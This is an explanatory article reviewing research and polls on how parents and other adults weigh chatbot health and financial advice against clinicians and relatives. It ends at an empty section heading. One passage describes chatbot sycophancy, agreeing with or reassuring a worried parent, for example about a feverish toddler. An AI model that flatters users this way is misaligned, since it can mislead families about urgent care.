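# How people weigh chatbot advice against clinicians and relatives in everyday family decisions

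## What weighing advice means and how it is measured

Psychologists who study advice examine how people who already have a view decide after hearing someone else's. For decades, the adviser in their experiments was another person or a statistical forecast. Families now also consult chatbots, general-purpose AI systems such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude that people question in ordinary language. Researchers therefore have a new adviser to compare with doctors, financial planners and relatives.

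Suppose a two-year-old has a temperature of 39.2 °C at half past nine in the evening, and her father is inclined to wait until morning. He types her symptoms into a chatbot, which recommends watching her at home and ringing a doctor if the fever lasts another day. A nurse on a telephone advice line asks how much the child has drunk and wants a doctor to see her tonight. The grandmother, on a video call, thinks she is teething. All three have given an opinion on triage, which means deciding how urgently a health problem needs care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Only the nurse is a clinician, meaning a doctor, nurse or other licensed health professional.

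The grandmother may have got the tooth explanation from a chatbot an hour ago without mentioning it. The father would then have source confusion, which means not knowing, or being wrong about, who or what produced a piece of advice. If he types "it's probably just a tooth, right?", the reply may also lean towards yes because of sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or reassure the person asking.

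### Trust and reliance

Trust is the belief that a source is competent and reliable, and researchers usually measure it by asking for a rating. Reliance means letting a source's advice change what one decides or does. Lee and See, whose definitions are used in much of the field, defined trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), a paper on health questions put to chatbots, supports this distinction by citing earlier experiments in which harder and less certain tasks changed how much people relied on an AI system but not how much they trusted it.

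People can trust an adviser without following the advice, or follow advice without trusting its source. The father may trust the nurse more than anyone and still stay at home because the clinic is forty minutes away and his other child is asleep. Or he may think little of chatbots but do exactly what the reply recommended because it is the only plan that lets everyone go to bed. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments on AI advice, Raees and Papangelis (2026) note that people may have to rely on a system they do not trust highly. The students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) trusted their human teachers more but relied on AI more. So even a carefully collected trust rating is a poor substitute for a record of what people did.

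### Weight of advice

When the decision is a number, there is a standard way to measure reliance. Researchers ask for a first answer, show the advice, and ask again. Then they calculate:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Suppose a couple plans to save $200 a month, a chatbot recommends $400, and they settle on $350. They raised their target by $150, and the advice was $200 above their plan, so the weight is 150/200, or 0.75. If they had instead heard the same $400 from a sister and settled on $250, the weight would be 50/200, or 0.25. A weight of 0 means they ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it fully.

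People usually move about a third of the way from their own first estimate toward the advice they receive. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets covering 17,296 people. The average shift was 32% when the description of the adviser suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality. These shifts are generally too small. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) explains that someone who gets an estimate from one randomly chosen person should, as a rule, average it with their own. *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* traces low weights to little trust in the advice combined with confidence in one's own first answer. A father who is already sure that a tooth is the problem, for example, is unlikely to change his mind much, whoever advises him.

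The formula can give weights above 1 or below 0. If the couple had planned on $390 and went to $410 after hearing $400, their weight would be 2. If they dropped to $380, it would be −1. Researchers commonly cut such values back to 1 and 0, and some drop cases in which the gap between the first answer and the advice is very small. How they handle small gaps can change the result. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), people made forecasts with recommendations from a firm's AI system or from a personal one. When each person's weights were averaged, the personal system received slightly more weight, 0.41 to 0.38. In a pooled estimate, which counts rounds with a wide gap more heavily, the firm's system received more, 0.65 to 0.55, though the margins of error overlapped a great deal.

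An average weight on advice can also hide differences between people. The typical mean in this kind of experiment is 0.3, according to *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*. That mean could come from ten people who each move three-tenths of the way toward the advice, or from three who adopt it fully and seven who ignore it.

The formula also doesn't suit the case of the feverish toddler, because "stay at home", "doctor tomorrow" and "doctor tonight" are not evenly spaced points on a scale. For choices like these, researchers count how often people end up agreeing with the advice, or how often they switch to it from a different first answer.

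### Following wrong advice and rejecting right advice

Giving advice a weight of 0.75 helps only if the advice was good. If $400 a month would push the couple into overdraft, the sister's smaller influence did them less harm. Where there is a right answer, researchers therefore check whether people followed wrong advice (overreliance) or rejected right advice (underreliance). Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) stress in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that overreliance is a behavior rather than a feeling.

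Suppose a woman asks a chatbot 100 yes-or-no questions and it answers 85 correctly. She rejects 5 of the 85 right answers, so her underreliance is about 6%. She follows 12 of the 15 wrong answers, so her overreliance is 80%. Judged by underreliance alone, she would look like a sensible, slightly sceptical user.

She gets 83 answers right by following 80 correct answers and rejecting 3 wrong ones. If she had copied every answer, she would have scored 85, but her overreliance would have been 100%. Final accuracy and the ability to catch errors are separate measures, and which matters more depends on how serious an error would be. In a pub quiz, copying every answer would be the better strategy. If one of the 15 wrong answers is "keep the child at home", her 80% overreliance deserves more attention than her score of 83.

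There is a further wrinkle, and it explains why so many experiments ask for a first answer. Suppose she had written down her own answers beforehand, and it turned out that she already held 9 of the 12 wrong answers she "followed". The chatbot talked her out of a right answer only 3 times. If she also had the 3 remaining questions right from the start and stuck to them, she gave way in 3 of 6 disagreements, or 50%. Raees and Papangelis lay out the possible combinations, and the ones that matter here are these:

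| First answer | Advice | Final answer | How researchers score it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Underreliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate self-reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance on the older count; left out of the stricter one |

In 20 of the 22 experiments in their review, people answered before they saw the advice. This makes the experiments somewhat less realistic. A parent often asks a chatbot before forming a view, and writing down an answer may make people more attached to it.

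### Avoiding and preferring algorithms

Most later work starts from two findings from before the chatbot era that seem to contradict each other. The "algorithms" the researchers tested were a statistical model and a plain average, not chatbots.

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, ran five studies in which people predicted how well business students would do, or how American states ranked by number of airline passengers. Participants then chose whether a human's forecasts or a statistical model's would determine their bonus. The human was either the participant or someone else who had done the task. Some participants had first seen the model's forecasts alongside the true results. The model outperformed the humans in every study, but people who had seen it make mistakes chose it less often. This held even though 610 of the 741 people who saw both forecasters perform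 saw the model do better. Most people who reported equal confidence in the two still chose the human, another case in which ratings did not match behaviour.

Logg and colleagues measured weight of advice instead. In their first experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, received the advice "163 pounds" and guessed again (he weighed 164). Some read that the figure came from an algorithm, and others that it was the average guess of earlier participants. Both descriptions were true, since an average is a very simple algorithm. The mean weight of advice was 0.45 when the advice was attributed to an algorithm and 0.30 when it was attributed to people. The team also asked 119 researchers to predict the result of a similar experiment about romantic attraction, and they expected the opposite, that people would prefer the human advice.

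To compare gaps like this one across studies with different scales, researchers use the effect size d, the difference between two group averages in standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how widely individuals spread around their average. Here the difference is 0.15 and the standard deviations are 0.37 and 0.35, so d is about 0.15/0.36, or 0.42. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If the weights followed a bell curve, a d of 0.42 would mean that a randomly chosen person from the "algorithm" group gave the advice more weight than one from the "people" group about 62% of the time.

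The two findings conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. The 2015 paper concerns what happens after people see an algorithm err, though Logg and colleagues point out that others often cite it as proof of a general dislike of algorithms. In that paper, participants who had seen no forecasts chose the model more often than the human. In the 2019 experiments, the preference for algorithms weakened when the alternative was the participant's own judgement, and among forecasting experts.

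Later, Jackson Lu of MIT and colleagues pooled 163 studies in *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*. According to MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025), they concluded that people prefer AI only where it seems more capable than a human and the task does not call for personal treatment. In one version of the analysis, d was +0.20 in favour of AI under those conditions, and −0.36 where the AI seemed capable but personal treatment mattered, which is roughly how people see medical diagnosis. In *Not all AI is created equal*, Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 effect sizes from 76,142 people and found a mild average aversion to AI (d = −0.21) that approached zero in the most recent years. An experiment from 2015 is therefore weak evidence of how a parent treats a chatbot now.

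### What each kind of study can show

Pollsters ask people whom they consult and whom they trust. With a representative sample, a poll can describe a whole country, which few experiments can do (20 of the 22 that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used laypeople or online crowd workers). But polls don't give people any advice to weigh, so they can measure trust and habits, as far as people remember and admit them, but not how much weight someone would give a particular answer.

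In a blind rating, people score answers without knowing who wrote them. Researchers can measure source confusion directly by also asking people to guess the author. The method isolates the effect of the words, but it leaves out the effect of knowing the source, as a father does when he talks to his mother. A high rating also doesn't make an answer correct, so somebody has to check that separately.

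Researchers can also swap source labels, the statements shown with advice that say, truly or falsely, who wrote it. If the text stays identical, any difference in response must come from the label. Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026), in *Trustworthy FinAInce*, note that identical text also removes differences in advice style, meaning the tone, structure and reasoning that make advice sound like it came from an expert, a peer or a machine. Comparing real answers keeps those differences, but the content and quality vary too. To address this, they wrote the same financial facts and recommendation in several styles and showed each version with a correct label, no label or a wrong one.

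Like many label studies, this one was a vignette experiment, in which people judge or decide about a short written situation that is not their own. A companion paper, *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026), acknowledges that participants reported what they intended to do and made no actual financial decisions. Advice from relatives is especially hard to study this way. A researcher can label a paragraph "certified planner" and most readers will accept it, but the label "your sister" can't recreate a relationship built over decades. This may be one reason why direct comparisons with relatives are scarce.

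Studies of live conversations come closer to how families actually decide. People write their own messages, read the replies and then decide, so researchers can catch failures that ready-made text hides, such as a father forgetting to mention that his child has drunk nothing since noon. But reliance is harder to measure. Ibrahim and colleagues note that a chatbot's influence spreads over many exchanges, and that people may accept one part of a reply and ignore another, so there is often no single piece of advice to put into the formula. Logs of real conversations have the same problem, and they record what users type next but, as *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out, mostly not their private beliefs or later decisions. Experimenters who write the scenario themselves know the right answer, but then the decision is not really the participant's own.

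The remaining method is to ask people weeks later what they did and how it turned out. Ibrahim and colleagues want more of this for advice whose consequences take time. They suggest counting it as overreliance when someone relies on the chatbot and does not reach the desired outcome. This is a rough measure for a sick child, because most feverish toddlers recover whatever their parents decide, and some have a bad night even after sound advice. Without a comparison group that got different advice or none, a follow-up can establish that a father kept his daughter at home and that she recovered, but not whether the chatbot affected either.

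## Whom adults ask about health: the KFF polls of 2026

Four in five American adults asked a health professional about their health in the past year, and about one in three asked a chatbot, according to KFF (2026), a US health policy organisation that regularly polls the public. KFF surveyed 1,343 adults in English or Spanish between 24 February and 2 March 2026. Of these, 1,019 belonged to a panel whose members a survey firm had picked at random, and KFF reached the other 324 through randomly generated prepaid mobile numbers. It weighted the answers to match the population on age, education, race, party and how often people go online.

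KFF asked adults whether they had sought information or advice about their physical or mental health from various sources in the past year. Of those asked, 80% had turned to health professionals, 68% to search engines and 32% to "AI tools or chatbots" (29% for physical health, 16% for mental health). With a margin of sampling error of 3 points either way, the true figure for chatbots is probably between 29% and 35%. The shares add up to more than 100% because many people used more than one source. Some search engine users will also have read AI summaries above their results without looking for them.

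Relatives barely figure in this kind of poll. *Where Do Americans Get Health Information, and What Do They Trust?* (Pasquini, Stocking and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,111 US adults in October 2025 how often they got health information from seven sources. Of these adults, 85% got it from health care providers at least sometimes, and 22% from chatbots. The closest category to relatives was people with a similar health issue, at 66%. Relatives without a similar issue did not fit that category.

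### Why the polls disagree

Estimates of how many Americans ask chatbots about their health range from about a fifth to more than three fifths. KFF (2026) polled another 2,480 adults from 7 to 31 May and got a different figure than it had in the winter. Gallup and the nonprofit West Health ran a poll in late 2025, which West Health published as *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026). Pew returned to the subject in June, and *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports the results.

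| Poll | When | Adults | What counted as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pasquini and colleagues | Oct 2025 | 5,111 | At least sometimes | 22% |
| | | | At least rarely | 40% |
| West Health | Oct–Dec 2025 | 5,660 | Has used AI for health information or advice | 25% |
| KFF | Feb–Mar 2026 | 1,343 | In the past year | 32% |
| KFF | May 2026 | 2,480 | At least monthly | 29% |
| | | | Any answer but "never" | 59% |
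| Kikuchi and colleagues | June 2026 | 3,488 | For at least one of eight health reasons | 34% |

Reported use rose from 32% to 59% in about ten weeks because the question changed; actual use can't have grown that fast. The winter poll asked about the past year. In May, people chose from a scale running from every day to never, and 31% chose "occasionally" (KFF, 2026), an answer that could include someone who asked about a rash once, some time ago. The two Pew polls differ in the same way. In October, 40% reported at least rare use on a scale, but the following June only 34% ticked one of eight reasons, although chatbot use was growing throughout.

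The name for the technology seems to matter less. In June 2025 the polling firm Verasight gave random halves of a sample slightly different wordings. Of those who read "artificial intelligence tool", 52% said they had used one for health information in the past year (*Nearly half of Americans didn't use any AI health tools*), compared with 49% of those who read "large language model" (*Half of Americans didn't turn to large language models for health questions*). With about 500 people in each half, that difference could easily be chance.

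Gallup's figure of 25% is lower than KFF's 32%, but it covers the past 30 days rather than a year, according to an Associated Press story that PBS (2026) carried. Percentages also depend on which people they describe. Pew Research Center (2026) put its list of reasons only to the 1,919 people who use chatbots, and 50% of them use one to work out what is causing symptoms, which is 25% of all adults.

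The highest figure comes from Merck Manuals' *More than 3 in 5 Americans use AI tools for medical information* (2026). Merck Manuals publishes medical reference works and offers its own AI search tool, so it has an interest in the subject. But its figure is close to KFF's 59%, and it may also count occasional use. A fair estimate is that a third of adults use AI for medical information in a year and something over half have ever done so.

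KFF has asked its frequency question twice, so the growth is easier to establish. Monthly use rose from 17% in June 2024 to 29% in May 2026, and the share answering "never" fell from 63% to 41%.

### When a chatbot replaces a clinician

In the winter poll, 65% of those who had asked AI about their health gave wanting quick information or support as a major reason. Other major reasons were wanting to look things up before deciding whether to see a provider (41%), feeling more comfortable looking in private (36%), and receiving test results before being able to discuss them with anyone (28%). Cost was a major reason for 19%, and having no regular provider or no appointment for 18%. The lack of a provider or appointment was a major reason for 38% of users under 30, compared with 6% of those aged 50 and over. Cost was a major reason for 32% of users with household incomes below $40,000. The sample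 included only 458 people who had asked AI about their health, so the direction of these differences is more reliable than the exact percentages.

Of the adults who had asked AI about their physical health, 58% followed up with a doctor or other provider. Of those who had asked about mental health, 42% followed up with a professional. Younger people were less likely to follow up about physical health. Among adults under 30, 36% had asked AI about their physical health and 21% had asked but not followed up, which is nearly six in ten of those who asked.

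It is tempting to count everyone who did not follow up as someone who swapped a doctor for a chatbot. But most coughs never reach a doctor in any case. A chatbot replaces a clinician only if the person would otherwise have gone, and KFF's follow-up question doesn't cover that. Gallup's does. Raynes and Maese, in *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, report that 14% of recent users skipped a provider visit because of what the AI told them, while 84% still saw a provider. Of all the poll figures, this 14% comes closest to measuring reliance. (Gallup and West Health convert it to 14 million adults. By their own count about 66 million have used AI for health, and 14% of that is roughly 9 million, so the percentage is the better figure to keep.)

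The 14% depends on people's guesses about what they would have done without the chatbot, and it doesn't show whether they were right to stay at home. In the same poll, 19% said AI had helped them avoid unnecessary tests or procedures, and 11% said it had recommended something they believed was unsafe.

Most people, then, use a chatbot in addition to a clinician. In Gallup's poll, 59% of recent users wanted to do their own research before a visit and 56% after one, and 46% said AI had made them more confident in talking to a provider. But 32% of users in households earning under $24,000 had turned to AI because they couldn't afford a visit, compared with 2% of those earning $180,000 or more. For people who would not have seen a clinician anyway, the chatbot may instead replace a search engine, a pharmacist or a relative who has worked in a care home, though these polls did not measure that.

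KFF found that 16% of adults use a chatbot to decide whether to see a clinician at all, and the chatbot's advice could lead them to make a visit or skip it. Pew's figure is 15%, making this one of the few points on which the polls agree. In Gallup's poll, 42% of recent users had wanted help outside normal business hours.

Pew published its latest results in October 2026, from interviews done in June. According to CBS News' *Americans wary of AI in healthcare for diagnoses and insurance claims*, more than half of adults were open to AI analysing scans and lab results if a professional supervised, but people objected to AI driving a diagnosis. A quarter of adults nonetheless ask a chatbot what is causing their symptoms. These findings are consistent if the people who ask chatbots take the answers to a doctor, as most of them say they do.

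### The gap in trust between users and non-users

KFF found that 69% of adults who had asked AI about their physical health trusted it "a great deal" or "a fair amount" to provide reliable health information, compared with 18% of those who had not. For mental health, the figures were 62% and 16%. Sampling error for the users is about 6 points for physical health and 8 for mental health, too small to explain these gaps.

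One explanation is that people come to trust chatbots after trying them and finding the answers sensible. Another is that people who already trust AI are more likely to ask. In a group of 100 adults matching the poll, 29 have asked a chatbot about health, and 20 of them trust AI on health. Of the 71 who have not asked, 13 trust it. If asking never changed anyone's mind, 20 of the 33 adults who trust AI chose to ask, compared with 9 of the 67 who don't. If people who trusted AI were no more likely to ask than anyone else, about 5 of the 29 would have trusted it beforehand, and asking would have persuaded 15 more. The poll can't distinguish between these explanations because KFF questioned each person only once.

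There is some evidence that people who already trust AI are more likely to choose to use it. Kikuchi and colleagues found that 60% of adults who were more excited than concerned about the spread of AI used chatbots for health, compared with 21% of those who were more concerned. Excitement about AI in general is at least a step removed from trust in a particular health answer, though good answers could produce that excitement. Many of KFF's non-users also have little experience on which to judge chatbots. According to Guskin and Schreier (2026), in *Americans are increasingly using AI bots*, only about half of adults have ever used one. KFF also counts as a non-user anyone who tried a chatbot in 2024, got a silly answer and gave up, which widens the trust gap between users and non-users even if use has not increased anyone's trust.

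But many people ask chatbots about health without trusting the answers. Among Gallup's recent users, 33% trusted the information, 33% neither trusted nor distrusted it and 34% distrusted it. Only 4% trusted it strongly. KFF's figure of 69% is higher, but KFF counted "a fair amount" as trust, and Gallup offered a neutral option. Gallup's trusting and neutral groups together make up 66%. Pew's users were similarly lukewarm in October 2025, when 18% called chatbot health information highly accurate and 58% called it somewhat accurate. Among people who got information from health care providers, 65% called it highly accurate.

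In the October Pew poll, 45% of those who often asked chatbots about health called the information highly accurate, compared with 13% of those who asked sometimes or rarely. This could be because use builds trust or because people who get poor answers stop asking.

Comparing polls over time should help, because a change in who uses chatbots cannot by itself change how many people trust them. KFF has no such series on trust, but two of its polls asked similar questions about confidence. In June 2024, 42% of adults were confident that they could tell true from false information from a chatbot. In May 2026, 56% were confident that they could do so for health information from AI. Part of this rise may come from the wording, since the earlier question was not limited to health. Growth in use probably explains little of it. In May 2026, 69% of monthly users were confident, compared with 51% of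 everyone else. Even if use caused that whole 18-point gap, the 12 additional monthly users per 100 adults would add only about 2 points to the total. People who went from never asking to asking occasionally might add a little more. The rest would have to come from something else, such as better chatbots or greater familiarity with them.

Both explanations are probably partly true, but the polls can't show how much of the gap between 69% and 18% each one accounts for. The gap is therefore a poor guide to how much trust a first conversation creates. To measure that, researchers would have to survey the same people before and after they start asking chatbots, or randomly assign who gets to ask.

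In May, 80% were confident they could tell true from false when the information came from a doctor, and 77% when it came from family and friends. The figure for relatives need not mean trust, since people can be confident of noticing when a relative is wrong. People can also be confident in judging AI without finding its answers easy to check. AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), a poll of 1,036 adults in July and August, found that only 20% said it was easy to verify whether AI-generated information is accurate.

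### Chatbot use and vaccine beliefs

In the May poll, KFF (2026) also asked about the false claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine has been proven to cause autism. Among adults who use AI for health at least weekly, 35% called the claim definitely or probably true, compared with 20% of those who never do. The link remained after KFF controlled for age, race and ethnicity, education and party, but it does not establish that AI use causes the belief.

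The link between chatbot use and these beliefs is still a correlation. KFF did not establish what the chatbots had told these people, or whether they held the belief before they started asking. Someone who has fallen out with the family doctor may both doubt vaccines and turn to a chatbot. KFF's figures make this plausible, since 46% of adults without a provider they trust believed that COVID-19 vaccines had killed more people than the virus, against 24% of those with one. Having a trusted provider is not among the factors KFF names for the chatbot link. Social media use might also explain the link. Weekly users of social media for health were even more inclined to believe the autism claim (37%, against 16% of those who never use it), and Pasquini and colleagues found that 61% of those who get health information from chatbots at least sometimes also get it from social media.

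Belief in the autism claim has hardly changed, from 24% of adults in June 2023 to 26% in May 2026, while use of chatbots for health has grown quickly. This is weak evidence that chatbots don't spread the claim. Weekly use rose by 7 points between 2024 and 2026. If using chatbots weekly made each new user 15 points more likely to believe the claim, the national figure would rise by only about 1 point, too small a change for a poll with a 3-point margin of error to detect reliably.

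## How parents rate child health advice: the Kansas experiment

A team led from the University of Kansas gave 116 parents texts on child health, some by an expert and some by ChatGPT, and asked them to rate the texts without telling them who wrote each one (Leslie-Miller, Simon and colleagues, 2024, *The critical need for expert oversight of ChatGPT*). Polls, by contrast, ask people about doctors and chatbots by name. The team began soon after ChatGPT came out in late 2022, so they tested a very early version, which OpenAI has since replaced many times.

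The parents first recorded what they intended to do about several child health matters. They then read texts about medication, sleep and diet, and rated how moral, trustworthy, expert and accurate the texts seemed and whether they would expect to rely on them. The reliance rating is a parent's prediction of their own behaviour, so it is closer to a measure of trust than of actual reliance.

ChatGPT's texts changed what parents intended to do on all three topics. Parents' five ratings showed "little distinction" between ChatGPT and the expert. Where the ratings differed, parents found ChatGPT's text more trustworthy and more accurate, and said they would be more likely to rely on it. They did not rate it higher on morality or expertise.

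With only 116 parents, the experiment could not measure small differences precisely. If half the parents rated ChatGPT's texts and half the expert's, a difference would need an effect size d of about 0.37 to be statistically significant, so most small differences would be missed. If every parent rated both, smaller differences would be detectable. Chance can also produce a difference. Five ratings on each of three topics would make fifteen comparisons, and if these were independent, about half of all such experiments would find at least one "significant" difference where none existed. In practice, a parent who finds a text accurate usually finds it trustworthy too, so a chance difference would tend to appear on several ratings at once. The safest reading is that parents rated the two about equally. They may have slightly preferred ChatGPT's texts, but the sample is too small to tell.

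### "More trust than doctors"

The university's press office announced the result in Lynch (2024), *ChatGPT needs expert supervision to help parents with children's health care information*, writing that parents "trust AI more than health care professionals when the author is unknown". News coverage soon dropped the last five words. Fox News opened its story by saying that AI was gaining more of parents' trust than "actual doctors". It added that parents were turning to AI more than to health professionals, which the Kansas researchers had not measured. In Britain, The Independent ran the headline *Parents are putting more trust into ChatGPT than actual doctors, study finds*.

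The parents compared the paragraphs without knowing who wrote them, so their ratings don't support that headline. Experts were also involved in both kinds of paragraph. An expert supervised ChatGPT's output, and Leslie-Miller told the press office that some early drafts contained incorrect information. A parent using ChatGPT alone has no one to catch such errors, and the ratings can't show whether parents would notice them. Giving parents the faulty drafts would have been a more informative experiment, because it would have measured overreliance.

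It is unclear whether naming the sources would have changed the parents' ratings much. In *Perceptions of AI-generated informational texts and effects of the source* (2026), an experiment with 828 adults, readers of nutrition texts often overlooked the source. The makers of a Japanese app for toddlers' sleep told caregivers at enrolment that an AI wrote the advice, but 5 of the 23 caregivers later interviewed for *Feasibility and acceptability of Nenne Navi-AI* (2026) said they believed a human had written it. Some parents are wary when they think about ChatGPT as a source. In interviews for *Exploring the Acceptance and Opportunities of Using a Specific Generative AI Chatbot* (2025), parents of children with rheumatic disease doubted that it could handle complex medical information and worried that it drew on unverified material. So parents can distrust ChatGPT and still like what it writes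 when the texts are unlabelled.

Parents probably still can't tell from the writing whether a clinician vouches for it, as the Kansas experiment found. An early ChatGPT could already match an expert's prose with expert help, and newer models are unlikely to do worse. The 2024 result doesn't show how much expert help newer models need to get the facts right. The father with the feverish toddler can therefore learn little about whether to trust a paragraph on teething from how well it is written.

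### Two surveys of parents

The Kansas experiment can't show how often parents consult a chatbot or whom they ask first. Two American surveys covered those questions, but their figures differ widely.

*AI and Parenting* (Lurie Children's, 2026), a Chicago children's hospital's survey of 1,004 parents with children aged 17 or under, found that 81% had used AI to help with a parenting task. Of those, 43% did so weekly and another 15% daily. Ten months earlier, Verasight's *Parents turn to doctors first for their kids' health advice* had put chatbots last of six sources. Verasight asked 1,000 adults, "If you are a parent", which source they turned to first about their children's health and well-being. The published percentages include the 26% who answered that they weren't parents, so every source looks less popular than it is among parents. The right-hand column excludes non-parents.

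| First source of advice | All adults | Parents only |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor or paediatrician | 39% | 53% |
| Friends or family | 18% | 25% |
| Search engines | 9% | 12% |
| Social media | 4% | 6% |
| Forums | 1.6% | 2% |
| AI chatbot | 1.5% | 2% |

Most of the gap between 81% and 2% comes from the surveys asking different questions. A mother who calls the paediatrician about a rash, asks her sister about nurseries and has a chatbot plan the week's dinners would correctly count as an AI user in Lurie's survey and as someone who answered "doctor" in Verasight's. Uses such as meal planning explain only part of the gap, though. Among Lurie's AI-using parents, 53% had asked for health or medical information, which is about 43% of all the parents surveyed. Evidently many parents ask a chatbot about health at some point, but very few ask it first.

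The samples also differ. Verasight recruited its panel partly through random addresses and random text messages, and weighted the answers to match the population. But its "parents" included anyone who had ever had a child, so some were presumably recalling a time before chatbots existed. The parents in Lurie's survey were 38 on average, and the hospital does not say how it found them or give a margin of error. If it used an online panel, it probably overrepresented people who are comfortable with new tools. Guskin and Schreier found that only about half of American adults have ever used a chatbot, so 81% looks high, even for a younger group and even if some parents counted voice assistants as AI. Growth in use between the two surveys can explain only a little of the difference, since KFF found that monthly use for health rose by 12 points in two years.

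Lurie's most quoted figure is that 31% of parents had followed AI advice over their own instincts. Experiments measure something similar when they record people switching from their first answer to the adviser's, but here parents were recalling their own behaviour over an unlimited period. The figure doesn't show whether the advice was better than the instinct. If a father's instinct was to wait until morning and the chatbot advised him to ring a nurse now, following it would have been the better choice. Of the parents who had overridden their instincts, 30% did so on a health matter. That is between 7 and 9 of every 100 parents, depending on whether the 31% refers to AI users or to all parents.

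Half the parents said they always double-check AI parenting advice before following it, 41% sometimes do, and 9% never do. These figures probably overstate how often parents check, because careful parents are expected to. The hospital did not report which sources parents use to check, and a search engine may only give them another AI summary.

Parents were most hesitant to rely on AI for discipline advice (50%), ahead of health (38%) and emotional guidance (37%). This order seems to reflect how well parents think the advice would fit their family more than how much harm it could do, since a wrong answer about a dose of paracetamol can do more damage than a bad idea about bedtime tantrums. Whether to send a child to her room depends on the child and the family's beliefs, and the research that Lu and colleagues pooled suggests that people prefer a human for tasks that call for personal treatment.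 Still, 43% of the AI users had sought advice on behaviour.

### Grandmothers, in-laws and the chatbot

Verasight puts relatives and friends in the same category, so its results don't show how relatives fare on their own. The evidence on relatives comes mainly from small studies, most of them in Türkiye and South Asia, in which mothers describe their own habits.

Savaş, Tümkaya and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 first-time mothers they met at a hospital clinic in Istanbul for *Experiences of Primiparous Mothers Using ChatGPT for Breastfeeding and Infant Care*. One had plenty of people around her after the birth, but the youngest had a child who was already thirty. She felt that practices had changed since then and that ChatGPT seemed more up to date: "I trusted it more than the people around me." Another said relatives and friends sometimes looked at her strangely when she asked things.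 A third had people nearby but didn't want to keep asking them, and had no professional to call in the first days after leaving hospital.

All 15 mothers had used ChatGPT for infant care because the researchers required it, so the interviews can't show how common such feelings are. The mothers did have reasons for discounting relatives' advice that had little to do with the quality of any particular answer. They thought the relatives' knowledge was out of date, and asking them had social drawbacks.

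The same mothers turned to doctors for serious illness. One would ask ChatGPT about sleep or feeding but ring the doctor about a fever. Another, whose baby had severe allergies, took every question to a specialist. Savaş and colleagues read this as conscious, selective use, and for these two it clearly was. Other accounts fit that reading less well. One mother sent ChatGPT a photograph of her baby's umbilical stump every day to ask whether it looked normal. Another sent pictures of stools, because she had heard that mucus was a warning sign and didn't know what it looked like. Nobody checked whether ChatGPT's answers about the photographs were right. A third had a baby who was losing weight, and the hospital had mentioned formula or a stay in intensive care. She had ChatGPT draw up a feeding schedule and remembered it encouraging her with phrases like "You can do it". She was in contact with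 a hospital, and the encouragement may have been what she needed. Still, asking the doctor about serious things only works if parents can recognise what is serious, and these mothers were using the chatbot to help them decide that.

Erol and Erol (2026), in *Is it a Reliable Guide or a Source to be Approached with Caution?*, collected written answers from 30 parents of children under three, also in Türkiye. They describe a minority who apply the chatbot's suggestions directly and a larger group who filter them through what they know of their child or take them to a professional. The difference is small, with four parents cited for the first habit and six for the other two together. One parent described turning to AI for help that used to come from grandparents and doctors. In the past, this parent wrote, "our parents passed down their experiences", but nuclear families had lost that. The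 family used to take the children to the doctor for the smallest things, day or night. Now they ask AI directly, which the parent said saves time and money.

Mothers who live with relatives may turn to chatbots partly to avoid judgement. For *Beyond Judgment*, Sharmin and Ratna (2026) surveyed 107 mothers and pregnant women, mostly South Asian, in January 2026. When asked whether they preferred chatbots because chatbots answer without judgement or criticism, 43% said sometimes, 20% said often or always, and 20% said never. One mother asked ChatGPT for menus for her underweight daughter, who had a poor appetite, because whenever she raised the problem with people, they told her that she couldn't feed the child properly or was too strict about sugar and salt. Women in joint families, where several generations share a home, more often valued the absence of judgement, while those in nuclear families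 put more weight on accuracy. This difference was only marginally significant (p = .05) in a small sample, and the researchers treat it as exploratory.

When the researchers asked about the trade-off between accuracy and warmth, 57% of the women said they still missed human warmth and saw the chatbot as a tool. Only 10% said that escaping human judgement mattered more. On another question, 26% got more peace of mind from a chatbot's logical explanation than from a person's "it's okay", 20% did not, and 54% thought the two served different purposes. Many of these women seem to want facts from the chatbot and comfort from people, but sometimes find that the people who could comfort them also criticise them.

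In Sharmin and Afrin (2026), *Avoiding Social Judgment, Seeking Privacy*, 41% of 109 South Asian mothers said that they avoided asking questions in Facebook parenting groups for fear of "mom-shaming" and preferred a chatbot. The paper very probably describes the same women as the other survey, so it shouldn't count as independent support. Its survey opened on the same day, closed a week later and has almost identical numbers of employed, pregnant and first-time mothers. The question also combined avoiding the groups with preferring a chatbot, so mothers who agreed with only one of these had no good answer to give. Because the researchers recruited mainly through Facebook, they would also have missed mothers who had left it.

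Convenience matters as well as judgement. In *Exploring Women's Perspectives on Receiving AI-Enabled Digital Support for Infant Feeding* (2026), women saw AI support as most useful late at night, when the baby is screaming and the telephone lines have closed. Even a trusted grandmother may be asleep at that hour.

### Feeding and vaccines: does the advice change anything?

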